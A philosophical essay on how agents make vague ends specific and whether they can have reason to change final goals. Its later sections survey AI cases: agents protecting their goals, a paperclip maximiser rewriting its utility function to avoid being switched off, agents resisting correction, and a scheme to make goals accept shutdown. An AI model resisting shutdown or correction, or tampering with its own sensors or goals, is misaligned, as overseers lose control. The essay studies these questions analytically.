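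## Making a vague end more specific

Armstrong's method fits numbers to a person's existing preferences. But a person with vague ends can also think about what those ends amount to, and so make them definite enough to act on. Philosophers call this specification. If specification is reasoning about ends, an agent can begin with much less than a utility function and work towards one.

### Deciding what an end amounts to

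Aristotle writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal, only about how. In 1962 the philosopher Aurel Kolnai made the opposite claim in the title of a paper, "Deliberation Is of Ends". David Wiggins, Henry Richardson and Elijah Millgram have since also written about the idea that people often have to settle what an end consists of before they can look for means to it.

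Aristotle may have left room for reasoning that makes a vague end more specific. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, points out that a thing can serve an end in two ways. A drug relieves pain by causing the relief, and we know what relief is before we choose the drug. Other things serve an end by being part of it. Listening to a friend in trouble, for example, is part of being loyal to her. On this reading, Aristotle thought that working out what an end consists in was an intellectual problem and a task for practical wisdom.

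The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* gives loyalty to friends as an example of an end that people hold without being clear what it requires. Suppose a woman wants to be loyal to a friend who is about to marry a man she distrusts. She can't yet look for the best means to loyalty, or rank outcomes by how loyal they are, because she doesn't know whether loyalty calls for warning her friend or standing by her. She thinks about other friendships, what she would want in her friend's place, and how much honesty matters to her. She decides that loyalty here means saying what she thinks once, in private, and then supporting whatever her friend decides. She can then look for means, such as a quiet evening to talk.

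Large projects can have the same problem. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, describes Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and the firm Matra Transport spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A traveller would sit down, enter a destination and ride there without changes or stops. Millgram argues that nobody could yet say what to build, even though many commuters would want it built. The goal was too vague for a supplier to bid on a single part, so the designers had to finish deciding what the goal was as they designed the system.

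Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats specification as a relation between two ends or norms, distinct from both deducing a conclusion from a rule and finding means to an end. Specification is possible only because the ends and norms we start with are not absolute, meaning that they don't cover every possible act without exception. If "support your friends" were absolute, it would forbid the woman to say anything against the marriage. Since it isn't, she can work out where it applies without giving it up. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), also applies this idea to ultimate ends, which people value solely for their own sake.

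Petersen's paperclip maximiser shows how much can depend on the details. Its designers told it to make as many paperclips as possible, but they didn't say whether C-clamps count, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at the first use, or exact copies inside a computer simulation. Showing the machine a sample and telling it to make "things like this" doesn't specify which respects matter, since the sample also has a history and a coating of dust. The designers also didn't say whether a paperclip must have some chance of being useful. If it must, the machine is much less dangerous, because even clips just like those on our desks wouldn't count if it had turned all the paper and all the people into more clips.

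None of this shows that a person can specify an end well or badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are no straightforward criteria for success, and it is often unclear when the end has been specified enough. This encourages the view, widespread in the social sciences, that nobody reasons about final ends. Richardson concedes that showing that people deliberate about ends would be a merely verbal victory unless such deliberation can also be rational.

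### Coherence as the standard

Petersen answered Hume's dilemma by arguing that coherence can guide an agent in correcting its ends without being a further end. An agent that seeks coherence looks for the goals, plans and beliefs that fit together best, and it may revise any of them.

Beliefs can affect goals. A paperclip maximiser that believes a certain material doesn't exist must drop the goal of making clips from it. Goals also affect beliefs, because the machine can't investigate everything. If it suspects that a stronger, lighter material would help it make more clips, it has a reason to study materials science.

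When a goal and a belief conflict, either may give way, depending on what else the person thinks. Someone who wants grapes that seem out of reach may keep the desire and devise a new way to get them, or let the desire fade. Petersen compares this to seeing a tiny flying elephant. Someone who has just taken a hallucinogen should distrust his eyes, but someone visiting a secret genetic engineering laboratory might do better to revise his beliefs about elephants.

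One way to make coherence more exact is to treat it as a problem like planning the tables at a wedding. The planner gives each pair of guests a positive or negative score for how well they get on, and looks for the seating with the highest total. Even a supercomputer can't generally find the best arrangement in a reasonable time, but the woman's problem is small enough to do by hand. Suppose she scores two versions of loyalty by how well they fit with two other things she cares about:

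| Version of loyalty | Honesty | Keeping the friendship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support her whatever she does | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| Speak once, then support her | +3 | −3 | 0 |

Speaking once fits slightly better. But if the woman comes to believe that her friend would take it worse than she had thought, and the −3 for the friendship becomes −5, the total for speaking falls to −2 and silent support fits better. The new belief changes her view of what loyalty requires without giving her another end.

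The example also shows a weakness of coherence as a standard. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) warns that the most coherent set of goals may change radically when circumstances change only a little. A person who always adopted the most coherent set might never finish anything, and the woman would be a poor friend if her idea of loyalty changed with every rumour. The dissertation concludes that coherence is not enough without some stability over time. Coherence at a single moment can't determine how much stability is needed.

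### Whether coherence only sorts ends already held

The scores in the table depend on how much the woman already cares about honesty and about her friend. A follower of Hume can therefore accept the account and say that she has only sorted out ends she already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view, on which a person can criticise her desire for leisure because it gets in the way of professional success, which matters more to her, but has no standard beyond her own ends by which to judge them.

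The objection is right about the standard, but it misdescribes what the standard produces. "Speak once, then support her" was not one of the woman's ends until she thought of it. Thinking of it was a large part of her reasoning, since the table can only be used to compare versions already proposed. The new end also doesn't follow logically from her old ones, and another person with the same starting ends might have thought of a different version that fitted just as well.

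Repeated revision can also take a person a long way from where she began. Richardson argues in *Practical coherence* (1994) that a person supports her norms by connecting them with one another, rather than by deriving all their support from a few top principles. If any norms are secure starting points, they are likely to be specific and scattered. On this view, no single end has to survive every revision. The woman might later decide that her new idea of loyalty conflicts with her lifelong wish never to upset anyone, and give up the wish, even though it was one of the reasons she hesitated to speak.

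But coherence gives no reason to revise ends that already fit together. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Specification would only help this Caligula decide which kinds of suffering to cause. An agent also could not seek only coherence. Petersen says it must already have something to satisfy, such as a desire for food. An agent with no ends would have no conflicts among them, so coherence alone would never lead it to want anything.

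### Blending a complex end from simple ones

If the search for coherence has to start from existing ends, a machine's designers must choose those ends. Petersen proposes giving the machine many simple, concrete ends, which it would blend into a single complex one as it seeks coherence. He calls such agents "miktotelic", from the Greek for blended goals.

The idea comes from a debate about what a frog has in mind when it snaps at a small dark moving thing. If it snaps at metal balls as readily as at flies, we could equally well say that it is after flies, food or dark spots. But suppose it can also sense heat and smell, remembers what was worth catching, and leaves for a better pond when it gets too many metal balls. Fewer descriptions now fit, and "flies" becomes more plausible. Similarly, a machine that gets rewards only for camera images of paperclips may be after only images. If it also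 gets rewards for the feel of wire going in and the sound of clips landing on the pile, it is more plausibly after paperclips.

For an end as abstract as human happiness, the signals might include smiles, laughter, contented sighs, people's own reports, certain brain scans and the absence of coercion. A machine that pursued only smiles might cover everything in tiny smiling faces. One that had to balance all these signals might start to theorise about them and notice that something underlies most of them. Petersen stresses that this is only a possibility.

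He thinks that people specify their own ends in much the same way, and his example is Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Columbia University who had an offer from Harvard. When the philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested that he apply his own theories, Raiffa is said to have replied, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." In fact, Raiffa and his wife did score and weigh ten objectives. Petersen makes up scores for three:

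| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Columbia has the higher total score, 20 to 19, but Harvard scores higher on two of the three objectives. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins 69 to 61. Someone must therefore set the weights before the scores can determine the choice.

Petersen argues that people fret over such choices because they think one balance would be better for them but don't know which. In his view, since some balances are better than others, there is a further, complex value for them to learn about, something like happiness. But people might also fret when there is no best balance to find. For example, someone with incomplete preferences between two jobs may worry about the choice for just as long.

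Once the Raiffas had done the sums, they committed themselves to the decision in every way except formally, and waited a week to see how they slept. They could learn something from their sleep that was not in their scores. This makes the process a little more like learning about the world, where new observations keep arriving and may upset a coherent set of beliefs. The couple were finding out what they felt, as a follower of Hume would point out, but they could hardly have done so without first working out a definite plan to react to.

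A machine's designers also face what Petersen calls the recipe problem. They must find the simple ends, and the rules for trading them off, that produce the complex end they had in mind. Cooks can work out a recipe by trial and error, but the designers of a superintelligent machine might be unable to correct their first error.

### Splitting an act into finer acts

Specifying an end takes time, and London and Mohseni model what a person gains from that reflection. In their main illustration, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild, and both claim it. At first they see only two possibilities, dividing it or fighting over it, and whatever one gains the other loses. After some thought, the arborist realises that she cares about the seeds, from which she can grow more trees. The baker wants the rind for his pastries. "Divide the orange" therefore covers several different acts,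 and giving her the seeds and him the rind is better for both of them than an even split.

The model builds on Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent assigns probabilities to her own acts as well as to everything else. A refinement splits an act A into two versions that she hadn't distinguished before. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values she will give to the two versions, and let q be the probability that she does the first version if she does A. She doesn't know these numbers in advance, but she has expectations about them.

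London and Mohseni require those expectations to obey what they call the refinement reflection principle:

U₀(A) = E[ q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂ ]

U₀(A) is how much she values A now, and E is the average over everything she thinks refinement might show. By this principle, if she expects to value A more after thinking about it, she should already value it more.

Their theorem guarantees an expected gain from free reflection on the act she currently ranks highest, given this principle and some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ. The proof is that she gets a weighted average of two numbers before refining and can choose the larger afterwards. The larger is never less than the average, and is greater whenever the two numbers differ and both have some weight.

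Suppose a year's leave from work is worth 10 to someone, and she has no better option. She thinks there is an even chance that, on reflection, she would find two equally likely ways of spending the year, worth 14 and 6. Otherwise, she would find two ways worth 10 each. The average is 10 in either case, so her present valuation obeys the principle. But if she reflects first, she can choose the best way, which gives an expected value of 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12, a gain of 2. If the effort of reflecting reduces this value by 1, she still comes out ahead with 11, but if it reduces it by 3, she is left with 9 and should simply take the leave.

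She could keep dividing the best version as long as the next round's expected gain is at least as large as its cost. If the expected gains are 2, 1.2 and 0.5 and each round has a cost of 1, she should do two rounds, for a net gain of 1.2.

The theorem doesn't apply to every act. If she also has an option worth 5 that could at best split into versions worth 9 and 1, thinking about it won't help her, because she would still prefer the leave. London and Mohseni also describe acting without refinement as "strictly dominated", which overstates the result, because decision theorists normally use that phrase for an option that does worse whatever happens. In the example, reflection has an even chance of revealing nothing useful, and if it takes any time or effort, she will then be worse off for having tried.

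The results for two people are more surprising. In a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player can raise the total expected payoff of the best equilibrium by splitting an act into more specific versions, because sometimes one version will suit both players better and they will settle on it. The players must think such a version may exist, which rules out games like chess and poker. In bargaining, both sides can expect to gain if they may turn out to care about different things. In the extreme case, like that of the orange, an even split gives each person half of what they want, while dividing the orange by parts gives each person everything they want.

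### Whether refinement changes values or only options

The arborist wanted the seeds all along. She noticed that one way of dividing the orange would give them to her, so the story seems to be about discovering an option rather than acquiring a new value.

London and Mohseni describe inquiry both as changing an agent's values and as making them more specific. They contrast their approach with Levi's, in which a person looks for the right weights for fixed values, and say that inquiry "can alter values themselves". But they also say that the changes they model come from specifying commitments the agent already endorses, and they speak of her "underlying values". The mathematics fits the second description better, because the ordinary agent's utilities are a coarse part of the idealised agent's, and the idealised agent has already drawn every distinction.

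The theorem uses only the person's expectations about how she will value the finer acts, so it doesn't need the idealised agent. She can have these expectations whether she will discover those values or make them up. The woman with the engaged friend might expect to find some version of loyalty that she thinks better than silence, even though her present values don't determine which version. The calculation would be the same as for the year's leave.

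The reflection principle is harder to defend in her case, however. If reflection uncovers values that someone already has, her present valuation is an estimate of them, and it makes sense to match it to the better estimate she expects to have later. But suppose she knows that she tends to talk herself into things, and that a week of thinking about a job will raise her valuation of it from 10 to 12. Under the principle, she should value it at 12 today. She might reasonably refuse, because the extra 2 will come from dwelling on the job and not from learning anything about it. To apply the principle, she must already be able to tell whether reflection will clarify her values or merely change them.

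### Goals stated in concepts that a better theory drops

Refinement keeps an agent's old concepts and adds finer ones, but sometimes a better theory of the world drops the old concepts. The article *Ontological crisis*, on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a woman who loses her faith in God. Many of her aims came from that faith and may no longer make sense, so she has to rebuild her preferences around what she now believes.

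De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies the problem for machines. Suppose designers build a machine that knows classical physics and give it the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. Its utility function assigns numbers to states defined by atoms, and its new theory may not describe any such states. Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, which don't depend on its theory. But they care about the room's actual temperature, and a machine with that goal might tamper with its thermometer.

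De Blanc proposes translating each state in the new theory into the old one. A new state may correspond to several old states with different probabilities, in which case its utility is the probability-weighted average of theirs. To find a good translation, a program also looks for one from old states to new, and adjusts the two together until each theory can reproduce the other's predictions. For example, the machine should be able to translate a new state into the old theory, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new theory predicts. The two theories' predictions of what the machine will observe should also match.

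He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best translation from ten runs of the program, the new ends correspond to the old ends, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle square corresponds about equally to the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end.

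Most people would expect that, but a slightly different goal is harder to translate. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third square from the left, which in the old corridor was also the square next to the right-hand end. In the new corridor these are different squares, and the same translation gives the third a utility of about 0.5 and the fourth a utility of 1, so the agent would go to the fourth. Its designers may have wanted it next to the end, or they may have wanted it three squares along. The old utility function doesn't determine which, because both goals meant the same square in the old corridor. By choosing the fourth square, the program makes the goal more specific, much as the woman did with loyalty, but it does this by comparing the structure of the two theories, without considering why anyone wanted the goal.

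One advantage of ignoring the goal is that De Blanc's program can't favour a translation that makes the goal look achieved, because it judges translations only by how well they preserve predictions. Petersen warns that an agent that learns its own concepts may drift towards ones that have this effect. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and says that it suits only a certain class of theories and would take too much computation for large ones. He also suggests that designers could have the program translate the utility function into every theory the agent might adopt before they switch the agent on. The agent would then have a complete utility function from the start, but most of it would come from the translation rule and not from anything its designers had thought about.

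In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) has designers write the goal so that it doesn't depend on any particular theory. The agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then computes utility from that model. Since the designers can't know in advance what the model will contain, they write the utility function as a description that the agent must match to something in the model. In one example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designers might supply Smith's name, address and photograph, and the agent would have to find the part of its model that fits them, and then the part that represents his health.

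Hibbard mainly wanted to stop agents from deceiving themselves. In a simple test case, the world has three true-or-false variables, and the agent can observe two of them. Its goal is to set its own switch to match "the environment variable that is not observed". The agent can feed itself false observations, but it won't, because they would make it worse at estimating the third variable, and its switch would match that variable less often.

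The method works there because exactly one variable fits the description. If the agent's model had no unobserved variable, or had two, the goal would not identify anything. Hibbard accepts that any description relies on assumptions about the world. He says that designers who know nothing about an agent's surroundings can't write a goal of this kind. He also says that an agent that finds no match may fail, or may keep learning to try to find one. He expects matches to change as the agent learns, as he thinks they do in people.

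An agent that finds too many matches has to decide how to weigh them. Suppose John Smith's agent learns enough medicine to replace "health" with two measures, how long he is likely to live and how much pain he is in, and a treatment would improve one but worsen the other. By studying more medicine, the agent can learn what the treatment does to each measure, but not how much each should count as part of his health.

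## Whether an agent can have reason to change its final ends

An agent that works out what John Smith's health consists of is still trying to keep him healthy. It is harder to see why the agent would ever give up that end for another. If it judges the change by its current ends, it will usually conclude that it should keep them.

### Why an agent would protect its ends

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is to preserve their goals. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books and can rewrite its own program. A random fault, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, might give it the goal of burning books. It would then work against everything it now wants, so it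 has good reason to guard against such a change.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the argument for agents in general. An agent that keeps its present final ends will go on working towards them, so it is more likely to achieve them. This gives it an instrumental reason to prevent changes to those ends, even if it doesn't value stability itself. The reason doesn't extend to its instrumental ends. Bostrom thinks that for software agents, keeping the same final ends may matter more than survival. A paperclip maximiser would lose little if someone deleted it but an exact copy went on making paperclips.

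The argument resembles Hume's dilemma. An agent deciding whether to change its final end needs a standard for the decision, and until it changes, its only standard is the end it might give up. Even by that standard, replacing the end is sometimes the better choice.

### When an agent's present ends favour a change

Bostrom describes four situations in which an agent may have reason to change its final ends. Other agents may be able to see what it wants, and may refuse to deal with it unless it wants something else. They may also have preferences about its ends, which it could satisfy or frustrate by changing them. The agent may have a final end about its own ends, such as becoming compassionate. And if part of its utility function takes a lot of resources to store and will probably never affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete that part.

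Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, concentrate on dealings with other agents. In their example, a paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it safely could. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and makes its code easier for people to check. Suppose it has a 10% chance of surviving to make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if it doesn't change, and a 90% chance of surviving to make 500 tonnes if it does. By its original function, the expected value is 100 for staying the same and 450 for changing, so it should change. It would not have this reason to change if it were powerful enough to ignore the programmers, or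 if they couldn't observe its utility function at all.

The machine's new concern for people is sincere. When it later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to, and it even searches itself for any hidden mechanism its earlier self might have planted to restore the old function. The change was not arbitrary, because the old end gave the machine a reason to adopt the new one, though the new end doesn't serve the old. But the change wasn't a case of learning either, because the machine found out only that caring about its programmers would be useful, not that they were worth caring about. It would have had the same reason to care about their stamp collections if that had reassured them.

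Bostrom adds in a footnote that an agent might adopt an altruistic end because doing so would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere were doing the same. He points out that the agent could get the same result by acting as if it had the end. The paperclip maximiser can't get by on acting as if it had a different end, because the programmers want to know what it will do once they can no longer switch it off.

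### Three agents and a faulty chess program

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step in their model, an agent chooses both an act and the utility function it will have at the next step. Their example is a program that plays chess by typing its moves. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens.

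Suppose the program has ten games left, and its present function gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. If it keeps that function, it will win eight games. If it enters the command, it will no longer care which moves it makes and will win only one. The three kinds of agent value these options differently:

| Agent | How it judges the future | Keep the function | Enter the command |
|---|---|---|---|
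| Hedonistic | By the function it will have then | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, expecting to play as it does now | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | By its present function, foreseeing how it will play | 8 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command because its future self will score every game as 1. It would do so even if it foresaw that it would fail to win nine of them. The ignorant agent judges by wins but doesn't realise that a new function will change its moves, so it is indifferent to the command and may enter it by accident. The realistic agent sees that it would win seven fewer games after entering the command, so it doesn't change its function. To keep its end reliably, an agent must both judge by its present function and foresee what its changed self would do.

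Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent will keep choosing acts that are best by its original utility function, however it modifies itself. It may still rewrite its code to run faster. Hibbard had proved only that at least one of the agent's best plans leaves it unmodified. The ignorant agent also has such a plan, but it rates some plans that would ruin it just as highly.

Everitt and colleagues define a realistic agent as one that chooses by its original function and predicts its own behaviour correctly, so, as they acknowledge, it is nearly tautological that the agent does well by that function. The theorem also leaves out Bostrom's exceptions. In the model, utility can't depend on which function the agent has, so the agent can't want to become compassionate for its own sake. The rest of the world can respond to the agent's function only through what the agent does, so nobody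 can reward it for wanting something else. The model also assumes that storing the function uses no resources.

Many learning programs are not realistic agents. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), reinforcement learners that have no model of the world don't evaluate future scenarios by their present function, and others, such as Q-learning programs, fail to predict how self-modification will affect their later behaviour. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) adds that Everitt and colleagues assume a perfect maximiser, and examines agents that choose badly or have inaccurate beliefs. The chess program, for example, would enter the command if it wrongly predicted that it would then win nine games, even though it evaluated outcomes by its present function.

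Miller and colleagues would say that the hedonistic agent never changes its final end. They think that if a machine gives itself an easily satisfied function, its designers were wrong about what it wanted. It wanted a high score all along, and winning at chess was only a means. This is a reasonable way to describe the program, but it makes goal preservation too easy to establish. We can nearly always find something that stays fixed if we describe the end abstractly enough, as with the agent that valued whatever was in the envelope.

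### Whether giving up an end is a mistake

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that an agent makes no instrumental mistake by abandoning its goal. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the ends it has, and an end it has abandoned is no longer one of them. An online discussion of the paper considers an agent that believes it would be wrong to bring about a certain outcome. That agent might have a moral reason not to become one that will bring the outcome about, but Omohundro and Bostrom can't rely on such reasons, because their argument doesn't assume that there are any moral facts.

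The objection works best for ends that fade. Someone who loses interest in chess over a summer has not chosen a bad means of winning. But the chess program enters the command while winning is still its end, and it expects to win seven fewer games as a result, so it chooses the option that serves its end worse. The same would be true of a player who still cared about winning, saw her interest fading, and didn't revive it when she easily could have. The argument for goal preservation therefore counts only against changes that an agent chooses or could prevent.

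### Goals that accept correction

A realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a mistake in its utility function. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to convert nearly any goal into one that accepts changes requested through approved channels. In one example, an agent is moving towards a target and may receive a request to shut down on the way. It can refuse the request, or make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10, the detour costs 1, and there is an even chance of a request if the agent doesn't press the button:

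| Plan | Original goal | Converted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button and refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button and accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The converted goal gives each plan the value it would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused all requests, and adds a small bonus, here 0.1, for accepting them. The agent gets this reward as soon as it chooses and cares about no later reward, so it loses nothing if it has to shut down. It goes directly to the target and accepts any request.

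Such an agent allows others to change its goal because its designers gave it that willingness, not because it has found anything wrong with the goal. It would accept a change for the worse just as readily if the request came through the approved channel.

### Totschnig on fixed goals

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) calls the case for goal preservation the "finality argument". He thinks the argument treats an agent's final goal as perfectly definite and separate from the agent's understanding of the world, so that nothing the agent learns can affect the goal. He thinks learning can affect both what a goal means and whether the agent considers it valid.

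Totschnig argues that even precise ends leave room for interpretation. The definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and physicists define these in further terms that depend on their theories. If the theories turned out to be wrong, an agent might have to reinterpret a goal stated in metres. We would face the same difficulty if someone had left us instructions about phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning things released. We could follow what the writer meant at the time, which would make the instructions impossible to carry out, or try to work out what the writer would have meant if they had known modern chemistry. Totschnig compares this to the dispute over how to interpret an old constitution. He concludes that an agent that reinterprets its goal in ways nobody could predict is in effect choosing its own goal.

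As he recognises, defenders of the finality argument can reply that the goal nominally stays the same. They could add that a realistic agent would try to prevent a reinterpretation that it expected to lead to worse outcomes by its present utility function. But it can do this only if that function already ranks the outcomes on which the two interpretations disagree. If the function does not rank them, the agent has no reason to resist either interpretation. Goal preservation therefore protects an end only to the extent that the end is already definite, and most human ends are not very definite.

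Totschnig's argument about validity goes further. He expects a machine with a general understanding of the world to understand what goals are, including that a goal has authority only if some value supports it. Such a machine would ask what supports its own goal, and would adopt whatever goal seemed valid given the values it recognised. In an earlier paper, he considered four views of where values come from (the objective world, reason, evolution, and the agent's own will) and argued that we should expect the machine to change its original goal on any of them.

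Totschnig calls the argument about validity incontrovertible, but a machine could know that nothing supports its goal and pursue it anyway. Yudkowsky's imaginary mind could likewise know that saving the toddler was "fuzzle" and do nothing. An agent that discovers its goal has no support will change the goal only if it already tends to drop unsupported goals. If we count that tendency as an end, an earlier end justifies the change. If we don't, Totschnig still has to explain why every intelligent machine would have it.

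In the commentary *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) agrees that machines may well change their utility functions, but mostly for a different reason. An agent that would never knowingly change its function might still do so by accident, because it must predict the effects of its acts with a model, and a perfect model would have to be as complex as reality. Practical systems also often don't maximise expected utility, and may instead take the first act that seems good enough. Dennis thinks some of them might even change their functions deliberately.

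She also doubts that a machine must be able to change its highest goal to be fully autonomous. She imagines a system whose highest function measures how well it serves humanity. The system maximises paperclips until there are enough by that measure, then uses the function to select a new object to produce. The function never changes, but she thinks many lay people would probably call the system fully autonomous because it adopts and drops other goals so flexibly. She adds that a machine might be both autonomous and friendly if designers could choose the values that govern such changes. Totschnig, by contrast, expects machines to find their own values.

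None of Dennis's examples shows an agent with a reason to change its highest end. A change caused by an accident isn't made for a reason, and the system that stops making paperclips has a reason to stop only because of a higher utility function.

### Why a mind should have a fixed goal

The blogger nostalgebraist accepts that a mind with a fixed final goal would protect it, but asks why a mind should have one. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, he objects to a common picture of advanced AI in which a fixed goal forms a "wrapper" around the machine's abilities. These abilities, such as working out what people are thinking or finding simple explanations, account for everything the machine does well. The goal directs how the machine uses them, but nothing the machine discovers with them can change the goal.

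Human beings are intelligent but don't seem to work like this. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, a child who loves "spaceships" at eight loves astronautical engineering at eighteen and the physics of magnetic materials called spin glasses at thirty. A mind with a wrapper would have the thirty-year-old's knowledge, or that of someone far older, but would still use it to serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship.

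Some of his readers replied that a fixed goal is mainly a convenient assumption. It lets theorists show that a very capable mind with an absurd goal is possible, so we can't assume that a cleverer machine would see its goal as stupid and drop it. And a mind whose goals kept shifting would still have reason to gather resources. This is a fair defence of the assumption, but it doesn't explain why capable minds with absurd goals should be likely.

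A better answer was that minds with unstable goals have reason to acquire stable ones. Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want very different things, so human Alice will want to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. Each would like a single set of ends to guide their actions, though they disagree about which. Suppose each can produce 10 units a month of what she wants, but the other then destroys 8, leaving her 2. Both would gain by merging into one agent with a compromise utility function that gave each 5 units.

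But Alice's two selves are rivals, and neither expects to learn from the other. The eight-year-old has no reason to chain up the engineer, and might be delighted to hear about her. Another of nostalgebraist's readers suggested that a mind in unfamiliar territory can have reason to adopt a new value. Someone who believes in being kind and not stealing may find that she can't choose a charity from these values alone. She might adopt the principle of doing the most good, and limit it where it conflicts with what she already believes. Her old values give her reason to adopt the new one, which she can then use to decide many questions they left open.

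The werewolf argument therefore applies only when an agent's present ends oppose the ends it would otherwise acquire. People often look forward to having different ends, and economists and philosophers have explained this in several ways.

### Stigler and Becker on changing tastes

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that people's basic tastes hardly change. They treat households as combining goods, time and skill to produce what their members really want, such as good health or music appreciation. The utility function covers these products, and Stigler and Becker assume that it is stable and much the same for everybody. When behaviour changes, they try to explain it by changes in prices, incomes or skills.

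One of their examples is a person who listens to more and more music as she gets older. On their account, she has become better at appreciating music rather than come to care more about it, so each hour of listening gives her more of what she always wanted.

A simplified version shows how she could have a reason to acquire the skill. Suppose an hour at a concert gives a beginner 1 unit of enjoyment and an experienced listener 3, while an hour at the cinema gives either of them 2. The beginner will prefer the cinema and the experienced listener the concert, although both have a utility function that counts only enjoyment. If it takes 20 hours of concerts to become experienced, the beginner will get 20 fewer units from those hours than she would have from the cinema. Each later hour at a concert will give her 1 unit more than the cinema would. She should therefore start going to concerts if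 she expects to spend more than 20 hours at them after becoming experienced.

Her only reason to train is an end she already had, because she wanted enjoyment before she knew anything about music. The theory predicts, for example, that someone about to move far from any concert hall won't bother to train. But nobody can observe units of enjoyment directly, and an economist determined to keep tastes constant can always suggest an unseen skill to explain a change. Stigler and Becker accept that their hypothesis can't be proved directly, and defend it as a better way to do research than attributing behaviour to changes in taste.

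The account is less convincing for someone who comes to care about something other than their own enjoyment. Scrooge may become better at enjoying other people's company, but he also comes to want Tiny Tim to live. To call this a better way of getting what he always wanted, we would have to describe what he always wanted very broadly.

### Paul on choosing to become someone else

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers choices that would change both what a person knows and what she cares about. In her best-known example, a person has the chance to become a vampire. All her friends who have done it say they love it, but that a human can't understand what it is like. Paul argues that having a first child is a real choice of this kind.

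Such a choice raises two problems for decision theory. A person who can't imagine an outcome can't easily judge how good it would be for her. And even if she could, she would still have to decide whether to judge it by the preferences she has now or by the ones she would have afterwards. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child, and that her preferences will change only if she does:

| | Remaining childless | Being a parent |
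|---|---|---|
| Her present preferences | 6 | 3 |
| Her preferences as a parent | 2 | 9 |

If she evaluates the choice as the realistic chess program does, she will compare 6 with 3 and remain childless, but if she evaluates it as the hedonistic program does, she will compare 6 with 9 and have the child. She will be glad of either choice afterwards. The comparison of 6 with 9 also assumes that the two functions share a scale.

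Neither method seems right. If she always judged by her future preferences, she should take a drug that would make her delighted with anything. If she always judged by her present ones, she could never choose to have a child unless parenthood already appealed to her, yet many people who were indifferent to children don't regret having them.

Paul suggests that she choose instead by asking whether she wants to discover what the new life would be like and who she would become. She can understand this reason now, but it depends on her already valuing that kind of discovery as an end. It also gives her little guidance, because many unfamiliar lives would be equally revealing.

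Bostrom considers the same choice, and all his explanations also rely on an earlier end. Someone who doesn't much like children may already want to become a person who cares about somebody else for their own sake. Or she may want the experience and social role of a parent, which she can't have without coming to love the child. He also mentions people who would like to change some of their ends because their ends conflict.

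### Callard on learning to value something

The philosopher Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), thinks that people usually acquire new values gradually and by working at them, so it is a mistake to look for the whole reason at the moment of decision. She describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to care more about classical music. The student suspects there is something in it she can't yet hear, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a long symphony.

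If the student wanted only the chocolate, or a good grade, she would have no reason to go on listening once she had it. If she already loved the music for its own sake, she wouldn't need the class. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, which she recognises as a stand-in for a better reason she doesn't yet fully grasp. Stigler and Becker's listener, by contrast, can say at the outset exactly what she wants from music and is only getting better at producing it.

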